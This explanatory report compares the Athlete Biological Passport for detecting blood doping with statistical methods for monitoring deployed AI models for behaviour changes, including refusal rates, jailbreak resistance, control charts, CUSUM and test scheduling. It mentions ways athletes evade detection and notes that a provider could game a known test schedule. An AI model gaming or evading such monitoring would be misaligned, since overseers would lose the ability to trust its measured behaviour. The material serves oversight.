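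The population data remain useful even after five tests because they show how much an athlete normally varies, which five results are too few to establish. A tester could ignore other athletes and estimate both the average and the variation from the five results alone. Berthelot, Gelein and colleagues (2025) describe this approach and several extensions of it in *Z-scores-based methods and their application to biological monitoring*. With so few results, however, the limits have to be wide. If the five results had a standard deviation of 5, the limits would be about 115 to 165, and a result of 160 would pass.

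But the population figure for variation can be wrong for a particular person. Roshan and colleagues warn that a model with one fixed value for everyone loses sensitivity for athletes whose blood is unusually steady. The method of Sottas and colleagues instead estimates each athlete's variation as well as their average. It can also use different priors depending on sex, age, ethnicity and sport.

Sottas and colleagues present a real case in which an elite cyclist's haemoglobin limits narrowed from 124–172 g/L before the first test to 121–150 g/L after nine tests. A value of 160 g/L would have been within the original population limits but above the rider's individual limit. Several of the rider's markers were abnormal, and the authorities later convicted the rider of using a long-acting form of EPO.

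All these calculations assume that the early tests were clean. If the athlete in the illustration had already been doping and the first five tests averaged 150, the limits would be 136 to 164, and a result of 160 would no longer trigger an alarm. A later, undoped result of 135 would trigger one. An athlete who dopes steadily from the beginning can therefore end up with limits that fit the doping, although stopping or changing the dose may still reveal it.

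A separate weakness of the steroid limits is that current methods set them for one marker at a time (Eleftheriou, Piper and colleagues, 2025). Two values can each be within their limits even when the combination is very unusual. Eleftheriou and colleagues propose a model that evaluates the markers together, which should improve detection. Confirmed abnormal samples are scarce, so the model has to learn what normal combinations look like.

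### Altitude, dehydration and illness

An athlete's blood can change for many reasons other than doping. Haemoglobin is measured as a concentration, so it depends on the amount of plasma, the fluid part of the blood. If dehydration reduces blood volume by 5 per cent and no red cells are lost, haemoglobin rises from 140 to about 147 g/L. A long cycling race lowers the concentration because the body responds by producing more plasma. Garvican-Lewis (2020), in *A multi-parametric approach to remove the influence of plasma volume*, tested a correction for this expansion on 29 professional cyclists during a stage race.

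Air at high altitude contains less oxygen, so the body produces more of its own EPO. Robinson and colleagues show why it matters to record where an athlete has been. One of their subjects, an elite endurance athlete, sometimes trained at high altitude. When the model left out altitude, his upper haemoglobin limit for a test above 2,000 metres was 175 g/L. When it included altitude, the limit was 189 g/L, which made a false alarm less likely. After the whole series of tests, including altitude lowered his final limit from 182 to 171 g/L, because the high values no longer counted as part of his ordinary variation. This lower limit made later doping easier to detect.

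Bleeding, anaemia, rare blood disorders and inherited traits can also produce abnormal results. *Prohibited Olympic Medalist with PIEZO1 VUS Who Claims Innocence* (2024) describes a banned athlete with a variant of a gene that affects red blood cells. Doctors do not yet know what the variant does. Strict rules about when and how to take a sample reduce several of these influences, but they cannot remove a genetic one. The systematic review *Factors Confounding the Athlete Biological Passport* still calls the passport "rather robust", but that judgement is about athletes in general and may not reassure someone with a rare condition.

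### From an alarm to a ban

An alarm starts a review and does not count as proof, because many innocent explanations are possible. The laboratory result goes into WADA's database, where software compares it with the athlete's limits. The software reports an "atypical passport finding" if a main marker has a value that a clean athlete would produce less than once in 100 tests. For the whole series of values, the threshold is once in 1,000. Passport managers can also ask for a review without such a finding, for example after receiving intelligence about the athlete.

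The threshold for a single test is bound to produce false alarms. More than 30,000 blood samples a year enter the system, according to *The Influence of Training Load on Hematological Athlete Biological Passport Variables*, a study of elite cyclists. If nobody doped, a false alarm rate of 1 in 100 would produce about 300 false alarms a year for haemoglobin alone. An innocent athlete who gave 50 samples over a career would have about a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the results were independent.

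The probability that an athlete with an alarm is guilty depends on how common doping is in the group tested, so a threshold of 1 in 100 does not make guilt 99 per cent likely. In Robinson and colleagues' trial, the individual haemoglobin limits at this threshold identified 33 per cent of the samples from volunteers on EPO. At that detection rate, 84 per cent of alarms would be correct if 14 per cent of all samples came from doped athletes, but only 25 per cent would be correct if 1 per cent did. The same blood value is therefore stronger evidence in a group where doping is common, which is an uncomfortable basis for judging an individual.

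An article in the National Law Review sets out the steps after an alarm:

1. An expert who does not know the athlete's name classifies the passport as normal, suspicious, likely doping or a likely medical condition.
2. If the expert suspects doping, two more experts review it independently.
3. If all three consider doping likely, the authorities contact the athlete, who sees the documents and can offer an explanation.
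4. The same three experts consider the explanation, still without knowing the name.
5. If they unanimously find it highly likely that the athlete doped, the authorities bring a charge.

The experts can ask for the athlete's competition schedule and whereabouts. *Predicting Anabolic Androgenic Steroid Doping among Specialized Health Care Patients* (2025) also lists medical history and altitude training among the information they consider. At the hearing, the prosecuting body must prove its case to the tribunal's "comfortable satisfaction", a standard between the balance of probabilities and proof beyond reasonable doubt.

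Anonymity and the need for unanimity protect athletes from one expert's prejudice or error. The fourth step is the weakest because the people who judge the athlete's explanation have already concluded that doping was likely. Although the burden of proof lies with the prosecution, the tribunal in the case of the tennis player Simona Halep warned that a player without a convincing explanation runs a serious risk of being found guilty. An innocent athlete with an undiagnosed condition may have no explanation to offer.

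### The Halep case

In September 2023 an independent tribunal banned Halep, a former world number one, for four years. One charge concerned roxadustat, an anaemia drug that increases haemoglobin. A laboratory had found it in her urine sample from the 2022 US Open. The other charge concerned irregularities in her passport during 2022. The tribunal considered 51 of the 56 blood samples she had given since 2013.

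Halep denied doping and blamed a contaminated collagen supplement for the roxadustat. She also argued that her passport had always stayed within the normal range, and that blood loss during surgery and a break from training could explain the changes. The three passport experts remained highly confident that there was no innocent explanation. Each side called four expert witnesses, some of whom directly contradicted each other, and the tribunal upheld both charges.

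Halep appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which in March 2024 reduced the ban to nine months, a period that had already passed. The court accepted that the roxadustat had probably come from the contaminated supplement and found that she bore no significant fault. It dismissed the passport charge because it was not comfortably satisfied that she had used a banned substance or method, leaving only the violation from the direct drug test.

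The two panels applied the same standard of proof to largely the same blood record and reached opposite conclusions. This is a reason to be cautious about the experts' confidence, but one appeal cannot show how often passport cases go wrong. If Halep was right that her values had stayed within her limits, the dispute was more about how the experts interpreted a pattern than about how accurate the adaptive model was.

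### How much doping it detects

Trials in which researchers know who has doped are the best evidence of sensitivity. In the EPO trial that Robinson and colleagues used, 16 healthy men received EPO over two months and 16 others received a placebo or nothing. The doped men provided 178 samples. With a threshold meant to produce one false alarm per 1,000 clean samples, a population limit for haemoglobin identified 3 of the 178 (1.7 per cent), while the adaptive model identified 33 (19 per cent). With the Abnormal Blood Profile Score instead of haemoglobin, the population limit identified 31 per cent and the adaptive model 57 per cent.

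The two improvements worked together, and neither depended on accepting many more false alarms. In 1,039 samples without EPO, from this trial and two groups of athletes, each method raised only one or two false alarms. Those counts are too small to verify a rate of 1 in 1,000 precisely, and the clean athletes probably varied less in background than the thousands who now have passports.

Small doses are much harder to detect. Ashenden and colleagues (2011), in *Current markers of the Athlete Blood Passport do not flag microdose EPO doping*, injected ten volunteers with EPO twice a week for up to 12 weeks. The total haemoglobin in their bodies rose by 10 per cent, about as much as from two bags of transfused blood. The passport software flagged none of them while they were receiving the drug. With only ten volunteers, this result is still compatible with a true detection rate of up to about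 26 per cent. It also doesn't show what the software would have reported after the injections stopped, when the OFF-score is more sensitive. But it is clear evidence that an athlete can gain a substantial advantage while staying within the passport's limits.

The passport is especially important for detecting transfusions of an athlete's own blood, which leave no foreign substance to find. Umhau, Robinson and colleagues (2011), in *Detection of autologous blood doping with adaptively evaluated biomarkers of doping*, tested it in a blinded study with 11 doped subjects. The series of OFF-scores was abnormal in four of them and the series of haemoglobin values in three, with no false alarms on either. Testing only one of these markers would thus have missed most of the doping. Combining all the available tests in the most favourable way detected nine, so nine out of eleven is an upper estimate.

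Athletes have since adapted their methods. A 2023 study cited by the National Law Review describes doses below 10 units of EPO per kilogram of body weight every day or two, instead of 30 units two or more times a week. Some experts believe a small dose at 11 p.m. can leave no sign by 6 a.m. Catching it may depend on an unannounced visit at the right hour. The physiologist Carsten Lundby has warned that a cheat could train at high altitude and use that to explain blood changes caused by a transfusion.

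Athletes can also look up their own haematological data, though not their steroid data. A doping athlete could use these figures to learn how much they can take without exceeding the limits. Some ethicists have therefore argued for delaying access, but athletes have a strong claim to see their own medical data, particularly when it might reveal an illness.

Passport cases alone have led to relatively few sanctions. In *Future opportunities for the Athlete Biological Passport*, Krumm, Botrè and colleagues (2022) count more than 180 rule violations since the passport was introduced. The National Law Review reports about 500 charges between 2008 and 2021, but the two sources may use different definitions, so their figures can't be combined into a conviction rate.

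The passport may catch more people indirectly, by showing which athletes to test for drugs. Laboratories do not look for EPO in every sample, because the analysis is slow and expensive. Equey, Broséus and colleagues examined WADA's records for 2016 to 2023 in *Trends in the Detection of Erythropoietin Receptor Agonists (ERAs) in Anti-Doping* (2024). The authorities ordered an analysis for EPO or related drugs at 390,197 visits, and 522 of those visits (0.13 per cent) led to a positive result. In endurance sports the rate was 0.62 per cent for athletes who had given at least one blood sample for a passport and 0.1 per cent for those who had not.

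A sixfold difference suggests that the passport helps with targeting, but part of it may have other causes. Authorities choose which athletes need a passport, and these may be the ones with the strongest reasons to dope. Some may have tested positive before their first passport sample. Equey and colleagues, who all work for WADA, say that a more controlled study would have to examine which came first. They also cite earlier work in which positive results for these drugs rose two- to threefold when several sports introduced the passport in 2008 and 2009. That increase is harder to explain by the choice of athletes alone.

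### Whether it deters doping

Statistics don't show which athletes decided not to dope, so researchers have to look for deterrence in the behaviour of whole groups. Extreme blood values among elite cyclists changed markedly after the EPO test arrived in 2001–02 and again after the passport arrived in 2008. The National Law Review also mentions a sharp fall in reticulocyte percentages. These trends are good evidence that riders reacted, but they do not establish that fewer riders doped, because switching to smaller doses would also make extreme values rarer. Krumm and colleagues describe the effect as a "putative" reduction in the amplitude of doping.

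Clean athletes still benefit if dopers take smaller doses and get a smaller advantage from them. But Ashenden and colleagues' volunteers gained as much haemoglobin as they would have from a transfusion of two bags of blood, so the benefit to clean athletes could be modest.

Equey and colleagues looked for a deterrent effect by comparing athletes' first tests with their later ones. Of the 522 positive results, 43.1 per cent came from an athlete's first recorded sample. The rate of positive results fell from 0.31 per cent on a first test to 0.20 on a second, 0.14 on a third and 0.06 on tests 11 to 50. One explanation is that athletes take the risk more seriously after their first test.

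The fall in positive results has other possible explanations. Bans remove some athletes who dope, but so few athletes test positive that this is unlikely to explain a large fall by itself. The remaining athletes may have learned to use lower doses or different drugs. Most importantly, the athletes with dozens of tests are mostly established professionals, while first tests also include recreational and older competitors, who test positive more often. The figures therefore compare different groups as well as the same people at different times. They also cover testing in general, so they cannot isolate the effect of the passport.

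Blood data can be used to estimate how many athletes dope without identifying any of them. Sottas, Robinson and colleagues (2011), in *Prevalence of Blood Doping in Samples Collected from Elite Track and Field Athletes*, explain the principle with 200 athletes. If none of them doped, between 1 and 9 should have a haemoglobin value above 164 g/L. If 30 have values that high, something other than natural variation must account for 21 to 29 of them. The full method compares the distribution of the athletes' blood scores with two reference distributions, one for clean athletes and one for athletes taking small doses of EPO. The position of the observed distribution between these two gives the estimated share of athletes who dope.

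The method gave an overall estimate of doping in 14 per cent of 7,289 samples, collected from 2,737 track and field athletes between 2001 and 2009. The estimate was 18 per cent for endurance events and 3 per cent for others, and it ranged from 1 to 48 per cent across groups defined by sex and country. The share of athletes who doped was probably lower than the share of samples, because the authorities tested people with abnormal values more often.

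The estimate also cannot be used to identify which athletes were guilty. This became important in 2015, after the Sunday Times and the German broadcaster ARD obtained the underlying database. The IAAF (2015), the governing body of athletics at the time, replied that it had already allowed the trends to be published in 2011 and that the files contained confidential data about many innocent people.

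Surveys suggest much higher figures. According to *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports* (2026), an estimated 43.6 per cent of athletes in an anonymous survey at the 2011 World Championships had doped in the past year, while only 0.5 per cent of the official tests there were positive. The survey covered every banned substance and all events, so its figure should be higher than an estimate of blood doping alone. Part of the gap may also reflect the method of analysis. In *Hidden figures*, a later re-examination, one alternative survey model gave a rate close to the blood-based estimate for endurance athletes, though with a wide margin of error.

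In *Prevalence Estimate of Blood Doping in Elite Track and Field Athletes*, Faiss, Saugy and colleagues (2020) used the blood method to test whether doping had declined, as they expected, after athletics adopted the passport in 2011. The organisers of the World Championships took blood from all competitors in Daegu in 2011 and Moscow in 2013, 3,683 samples in total. Testing everyone avoided the bias towards suspicious athletes. Faiss and colleagues estimated that 18 per cent of endurance athletes were blood doping in 2011 and 15 per cent in 2013, a difference that chance could explain.

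The confidence intervals were 14 to 22 per cent and 12 to 19 per cent. By a rough calculation, they are compatible with anything from a rise of about 2 points to a fall of about 8, so the study neither shows deterrence nor rules it out. The blood scores measured in Moscow were also systematically lower. The researchers assumed this was a measurement effect and corrected for it, and the same shift among athletes in non-endurance events supports that assumption. Two years may also have been too short, since most athletes would still have had few tests in their passports.

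The results for individual countries varied much more. The estimate fell from 74 to 9 per cent in one anonymised country and from 89 to 25 per cent in another, but rose from 0 to 27 per cent in a third. Each figure is based on 16 to 31 athletes, and Faiss and colleagues warn that small samples can exaggerate the estimates. The two large falls are still hard to attribute to chance. Something probably changed in those teams, but the blood data cannot show whether the cause was the passport, a national crackdown or a different selection of athletes.

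## Building a profile of one model and setting alarm limits

Anti-doping laboratories measure the same few blood values in every sample, following common rules. A tester who wants a similar record of a deployed model first has to design a battery of test prompts. The battery has to cover behaviour that matters, give scores that stay comparable for months, and be large enough to distinguish a real change from chance.

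### What to measure

A single overall score can hide a serious change. Suppose half the requests in a battery are harmful, and the system should refuse them, while the other half are harmless but sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. If refusals of the harmful requests fall from 95 to 90 per cent and helpful answers to the harmless ones rise from 90 to 95 per cent, the average score stays at 92.5 per cent.

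In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) recommend sorting prompts by risk and scoring each group separately. In a small trial, they sent 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models, repeating each prompt three to five times. Code for databases and logins stayed stable across models, but tasks that required structured data often broke, for example because a model wrapped the result in extra fields.

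Five measures would cover most of the incidents of 2025 and 2026:

| Measure | Change to look for | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmful requests | The system helps with more of them | A stricter classifier can hide a less careful model |
| Refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous | The system turns away legitimate users | A more cautious tone can look like a refusal |
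| Blank, cut-off or malformed answers | Faults in the serving software | The tester's own length limit or network |
| Capability scores | Lost ability or reduced effort | A new answer format that the scoring rule rejects |
| Resistance to manipulation, such as jailbreaks or a user who insists on a false claim | The system gives way more often | The provider may block known jailbreaks but not new ones |

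### Fixed prompts and fresh prompts

If every run uses the same prompts, a difference between two runs cannot come from harder questions. But each run also sends the prompts to the provider, which may log them. The provider could later train a model on them, deliberately or as part of a large collection of user conversations, and the score would rise without any general improvement. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) describes a daily benchmark of about 105 everyday tasks whose questions are kept unpublished to avoid such contamination, but the providers still receive them at every run.

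Fresh prompts avoid this problem but may be easier or harder than the old ones, even if they are only reworded versions. *The Wording Effect* (2026) presents a program that rewords benchmark problems without altering the correct answer and then checks whether the model still gets them right. Rewording changed some answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, so a reworded set is not automatically equivalent to the original.

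A tester can combine the two kinds by writing all the prompts at the start. From a pool of 3,000, the tester might choose 400 at random to use in every run and divide the other 2,600 into twenty sets of 130, each used once. Random selection makes the sets equally difficult on average. The tester can also give each fresh set to an open model that runs on the tester's own machine and whose weights and software never change. If that model does unusually badly on a set, the set is probably harder.

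Leakage would appear as a growing gap between the scores on fixed and fresh prompts. One set of 130 prompts is too small to show a narrow gap, because at a refusal rate of 95 per cent its standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is 1.9 percentage points. Pooling ten sets reduces the standard error to 0.6 points, so the tester has to look for the gap across many runs.

### Keeping the scoring and the software fixed

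Testers often use another language model to classify responses as refusals or answers, and that model can change too. If a system refuses 95 per cent of harmful requests and the scoring model starts to misclassify an extra 2 per cent of those refusals as answers, the reported refusal rate falls by 1.9 percentage points even though the system itself has not changed.

To avoid mistaking a change in the scoring model for a change in the tested model, the tester can run a frozen copy of a scoring model with published weights. If the scoring model is available only through a provider, the tester can have it rescore the same few hundred human-labelled answers at every run. Any change in those scores comes from the scoring model. Before comparing results from distant dates, the tester can also rescore the whole archive with one version of the scoring model.

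Scoring by simple text matching does not drift, but it can mistake a habit for a lack of ability. GardenBench marks an answer wrong if it contains extra text, and Cummins-Mburu and colleagues found that Anthropic's models often added reasoning despite instructions not to. Claude Fable 5, the most expensive model in their study, passed 15 per cent of the code-breaking tests, while Claude Sonnet 5 passed 73 per cent. Extra text may account for much of that gap.

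### How many prompts a run needs

Suppose a system refuses 95 per cent of the harmful requests in one run and 93 per cent in the next. If each run uses *n* independently chosen prompts, the standard error of the difference is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two refusal rates. With 400 prompts per run, the standard error is 1.7 points, so the fall of 2 points is only about 1.2 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference that large, in one direction or the other, nearly a quarter of the time. With 3,000 prompts the standard error is 0.6 points and the same fall is about 3.3 standard errors, which chance would produce about once in 1,000 comparisons. To detect a fall of this size with a power of 80 per cent and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, the tester needs about 2,200 prompts per run.

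Using the same prompts in both runs can reduce this number considerably. For example, a system might refuse 380 of 400 prompts in the first run and 372 of the same 400 in the second, with ten prompts switching from refusal to help and two switching the other way. The tester looks only at these twelve. If the system is the same, a switch is equally likely in either direction, and a split at least this uneven occurs only about 4 per cent of the time. This is fairly good evidence of a change, although the difference between the two totals would be unremarkable without the pairing.

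The gain from pairing depends on how consistently the system responds to each prompt. If every prompt had the same 95 per cent chance of refusal in both runs, about 38 of the 400 results would differ between runs, and pairing would not help. Pairing helps when systems refuse some prompts every time and respond inconsistently to a few, as most probably do.

Repeating a prompt is not the same as adding a new one. A tester who sends 40 prompts ten times each also collects 400 answers, but a single prompt can distort the total. If the provider's filter stops recognising one word, the system may answer the prompt containing it all ten times, and the refusal rate falls by 2.5 points. That is a real change on one prompt but weak evidence about harmful requests in general. The number of independent prompts that would give the same precision is

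$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

for *n* prompts sent *m* times each, where *ρ* is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. If *ρ* is 0.5, the 400 answers are worth about 73 independent prompts. The tester should therefore calculate one average per prompt and treat the prompts, not the answers, as the sample. Repeats are still useful for measuring how much each prompt's result varies when nothing changes.

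### Control charts and cumulative sums

A tester who checks often needs alarm limits that rarely produce false alarms. An hourly test with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent produces about 88 false alarms a year for each endpoint. In their field study, Chauvin and colleagues found less than one suspected change per endpoint per year. Even if all those changes were real and the hourly test caught every one, about 99 of every 100 alarms would be false.

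A control chart, a method from factory quality control, sets limits from the history of the process itself. The tester runs the battery about twenty times while there is no sign of a change and calculates the average and standard deviation of the scores. The limits are usually three standard deviations above and below the average, and any later score outside them triggers an alarm. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a score will fall outside the limits by chance about once in 370 runs. That is about one false alarm every seven years with weekly runs, but about 24 a year with hourly runs. The tester should spread the baseline runs over different hours and days, since twenty runs on one quiet morning would make the limits too narrow.

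Control charts detect large changes quickly and small ones slowly. If the average falls by one standard deviation and stays there, each run has only a 2.3 per cent chance of falling below the lower limit, and the alarm comes after about 44 runs on average. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up small shortfalls from one run to the next:

$$C_t=\max\left(0,\;C_{t-1}+\frac{\mu-x_t}{\sigma}-k\right)$$

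Here *x*ₜ is the new score, *μ* and *σ* are the baseline average and standard deviation, and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation, usually half the shift that the tester wants to detect. The sum starts at zero and never falls below it. In the following invented series, *μ* is 95 per cent, *σ* is one percentage point, *k* is 0.5 and the alarm threshold is 5. Each run therefore adds 94.5 minus its score to the sum.

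| Run | Refusals (%) | Amount added | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 94.2 | +0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 95.3 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 4 | 93.9 | +0.6 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 93.4 | +1.1 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 94.6 | −0.1 | 1.6 |
| 7 | 93.2 | +1.3 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 93.8 | +0.7 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 93.0 | +1.5 | 5.1: alarm |

No score falls below the control chart's lower limit of 92, but the scores are consistently low from the fourth run onwards, and the cumulative sum passes its threshold at the ninth. With these settings, a lasting fall of one standard deviation triggers an alarm after about 10 runs on average. The cumulative sum gives a false alarm about once in 940 runs, compared with once in 740 for the chart's lower limit. The chart reacts faster to a sudden collapse, so it makes sense to use both. A second cumulative sum can detect rises.

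The baseline has to be accurate because CUSUM also adds up any error in it. An average of ten runs is typically wrong by about 0.3 standard deviations. If the baseline is too high by that amount, false alarms occur about once every 100 runs instead of once every 940.

Detecting slow drift also requires a fixed baseline. Suppose the refusal rate falls by 0.1 points every week. A tester who compares each score with the average of the previous ten will always find a gap of about 0.55 points, which is too small to notice, even after a year, when the rate has fallen by about 5 points. With a fixed baseline, the CUSUM above would raise an alarm in about the fifteenth week. Chauvin and colleagues compared each day's log probabilities with those of the day before. This method suits sudden changes but would miss a drift like this one. They mention CUSUM as an alternative they had not tried.

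### Tests that allow continual checking

An ordinary significance test assumes that the tester decides in advance how much data to collect and tests it only once. Someone who sends prompts in ten equal batches and repeats a 5 per cent test on all the data after each batch has about a 19 per cent chance of a false alarm. Sequential tests keep the false alarm rate at the chosen level however often the tester checks the data.

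In one such test, the tester starts with the number 1 and multiplies it after every answer. The multiplier is the probability of that answer if the system has changed, divided by its probability if it has not. To test whether refusals have fallen from 95 to 90 per cent, the tester multiplies by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947, for each refusal, and by 0.10/0.05, or 2, each time the system helps. The tester reports a change if the number reaches 20.

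If the refusal rate is still 95 per cent, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the number does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. After 100 prompts with 95 refusals, the number is about 0.2. With 88 refusals, it is about 35, and the tester can stop. This assumes that the tester draws the prompts at random from a large pool and knows the baseline rate precisely.

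Sequential tests are best for a question with a clear starting point, such as whether the system still behaves as it did at release. Over a long period without change, the test's number becomes so small that it takes a long time to rise again after a later change. If refusals fell to 90 per cent at the start, the test would need roughly 150 prompts to detect the fall, but if they fell after 1,000 prompts at the old rate, it would need roughly 950 more. CUSUM avoids this delay by returning to zero, but it will produce a false alarm if it runs for long enough. A tester can use CUSUM for permanent monitoring and start a sequential test with new prompts after each alarm.

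Testers who use these methods still have to use judgement to set the limits. Chishti and colleagues chose thresholds by intuition in their trial, and they list how to set thresholds for different risks and how many runs are enough as open problems. A tester can choose limits by weighing the consequences of a false alarm against those of a missed change. If a false alarm takes an afternoon of extra testing and a missed change could expose people to dangerous instructions, frequent false alarms are acceptable.

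### What studies of deployed models have found

Few projects have kept running a full battery of tests for long. DailyBench stopped after 40 days because of its cost, though it had spent only about $200.

For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) sent more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from 23 July to 12 November 2024. They wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 ways, for example with "I am a Democrat" at the front. The study cost about $400 a day. The researchers paid about $33,500 in total, and OpenAI and Google provided another $11,300 in credits.

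The design helped separate changes in the models from changes in the world. Some questions, such as how the election process works or what a candidate did before 2024, should have had stable answers. Others were about the current campaign, and 32 came from standard tests of mathematics, medicine and general knowledge. Eight of the models had no internet access, so a lasting change in their answers could not have come from the news.

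Cen and colleagues converted the answers into embeddings and measured how far each day's answer was from the average answer to that question. They found abrupt, lasting shifts on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. The 2 October shift appeared only in GPT-4o and coincided with OpenAI switching that alias from its May snapshot to its August one. The other two have no known cause. Most of the differences were in wording. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to predict the vote shares of men and women before and after 3 September, but afterwards it tended to begin with an apology.

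The shift on 3 September affected several Claude and GPT models at once, but not Gemini 1.0 Pro. Two competitors are unlikely to have altered several models on the same day, and the requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet went to a fixed snapshot. The researchers also switched to a different Perplexity model that day, so they probably edited their own software around then. An accidental change to the instructions sent with each question is a plausible cause, but it would not easily explain why Gemini and some groups of questions showed no shift. Researchers can check such explanations later if they save the complete text of every request, including the system prompt.

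The researchers traced one problem to their decision to save money by cutting off every answer after 128 tokens. Some models with a search tool used up those tokens restating the question, so their unfinished answers looked artificially similar from day to day. An increase in unfinished answers may also explain a mid-October shift in the version of GPT-4o with search.

In a study by Cen and colleagues, the models' answers fluctuated irregularly even at temperature 0 and without internet access. Gemini 1.0 Pro varied more than Claude 3 Haiku, which supports setting separate limits for each model. The study did not cover chat applications, because they restricted the number of questions and adapted their answers to earlier conversations. To test them, the researchers would have had to create new accounts every day.

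GardenBench is closer to what a small organisation could afford, since a complete run on 16 models costs less than $50. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues report daily results for 17 to 31 August 2026, although they ran some of the most expensive models less often. They found no steady trend in any model, but scores fluctuated enough to change the rankings. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than GPT-5.5 on 17 August and lower on 23 and 26 August.

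They interpret the fluctuations as a sign that models may both improve and degrade after release, but they report no significance test, and chance could explain much of the movement. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 73 per cent over the period and GPT-5.5 averaged 72. If each daily score varied by 2 points by chance, the model with the lower true average would score higher on more than a third of days. The two DeepSeek models fluctuated most, but they could not process images and took only four of the eleven groups of tests, so one changed answer moves their average by 2 to 5 points. Running the tests several times on the same day would have shown how much of the variation was noise.

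The same caution applies to an apparent success. In a trial run in July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached its highest score, almost 75 per cent, on the 26th, and its score fell the next day. On 29 July, OpenAI announced that it had changed the model after release. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest that the change may have caused the fall, but a score usually drops after an unusually good day even if nothing has changed. Chishti and colleagues suspected an unannounced change when a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, but with three to five runs per prompt, chance is at least as likely an explanation.

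Safety habits have shifted much more. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) counted how often models told users that they were not qualified to give medical advice. They sent 500 medical questions three times each to models released between 2022 and 2025. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2022, included such a disclaimer in 26.3 per cent of its answers, while the models from 2025 included one in an average of 0.97 per cent.

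The yearly averages compare different mixes of companies, whose models differed greatly. Among the 2024 models, Gemini 1.5 Flash included a disclaimer in 57.2 per cent of its answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5 per cent. Successive snapshots of GPT-4o are a better comparison. On 500 mammograms, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 11.7 per cent for the May 2024 snapshot to 1.7 per cent for August and 0 per cent for November, a decline too large to be due to chance with that many images.

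Sharma and colleagues searched for phrases such as "I am an AI" and checked answers by hand. They did not count advice to see a doctor, so some of the decline in disclaimers could be a change in how models express caution. They collected all the answers between February and April 2025, which kept the scoring and test software the same for every snapshot. The study therefore compares versions and cannot show whether any one endpoint changed over time. An application that used the GPT-4o alias throughout 2024 would probably have lost the disclaimers without any change to its own code.

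### What carries over from sport

The passport's central idea is to compare each athlete with their own history, and this suits AI models even better than athletes. In the earlier haemoglobin example, the population average has a weight of about one third in the expected value after the first test. Models differ from one another far more than athletes do, as the medical disclaimers show, so a common limit for all models would be nearly useless. If refusal rates had a standard deviation of 20 points between models and 1 point between runs of the same model, the population average would have a weight of only about a quarter of 1 per cent after one run.

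Data from other models still help in estimating normal variation, but a monitor of large commercial models may have only a few dozen to draw on, whereas anti-doping authorities have thousands of athletes. Those models run on different hardware and behind different filters, and next year's models may vary in other ways. With no prior information, 99 per cent limits have to be about five standard deviations either side of the average after five runs, and about three after twenty.

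Frequent testing largely makes up for this. Athletes give a few blood samples a year, but a tester can run a battery on a model twenty times in a week, and the model can answer thousands more prompts immediately after an alarm. An hourly test with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent produces about 88 false alarms a year. If the tester reports a change only when a second, independent test with the same rate agrees, that falls to about one. The second test may miss a fault that lasts only minutes. The tester can also run a frozen model through the same software at the same time as a control, which is not possible with athletes.

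A profile of a model records its behavior only at the times it was tested. If a provider changes the model and then restores the earlier version between two tests, the profile will not show the change or any fault it caused, because later answers contain no trace of either. Basing the alarm limits on more runs does not correct for this. Doping differs in this respect, because blood can retain traces of it after the drug has gone.

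A provider can run several systems under one model name and choose among them by account, region, request or time of day. A profile therefore describes only one route to the model, such as an ordinary account using one endpoint from one region. Results from a trusted-access account should not go into the same series. A few parallel profiles from different accounts would help show whether customers receive the same system, but each profile needs enough prompts to have useful alarm limits of its own.

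Both kinds of profile depend on a sound baseline. If a provider serves an unusually careful system during the first weeks, its normal behaviour can later look like a decline. A system that is faulty from the start can make the fault look normal. The tester can check the baseline against the results in the system card, but differences in prompts, settings and versions often make this difficult. Using fresh prompts and several accounts during the baseline period offers better protection.

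## Choosing when to test and whether to give notice

Even a test battery with good alarm limits measures a system only while the tests are running, so the tester has to decide how many runs to pay for, how to spread them over the month and whether to tell the provider about them. The best choice depends on what causes the changes the tester hopes to catch. Accidental changes happen regardless of the test schedule, but a provider that wants to look good can exploit a schedule it knows.

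### The chance of catching a change

Suppose a tester runs the battery at random times, on average *r* times a day, and each run during a change detects it with probability *p*. If the change lasts *d* days, the probability that at least one run detects it is

$$P=1-e^{-rpd}$$

With two runs in 30 days, a detection probability of 0.8 and a change lasting ten days, *rpd* is about 0.53, and the tester has a 41 per cent chance of catching the change. The table also covers the durations of three past incidents: 16 hours for Grok in July 2025, four days for the length instruction in Claude Code, and 44 days for the misrouted Sonnet 4 requests.

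| Random runs (each detects a change with probability 0.8) | 16 hours | 4 days | 10 days | 44 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 a month | 3% | 19% | 41% | 90% |
| 8 a month | 13% | 57% | 88% | over 99% |
| 1 a day | 41% | 96% | over 99% | over 99% |

The formula assumes that each run has an independent chance of detecting a change. If the battery has no probe for one in five changes, more runs cannot raise the overall chance of detection above 80 per cent. A detection probability of 0.8 is also too high for a fault like the misrouting, which at first affected fewer than one request in a hundred.

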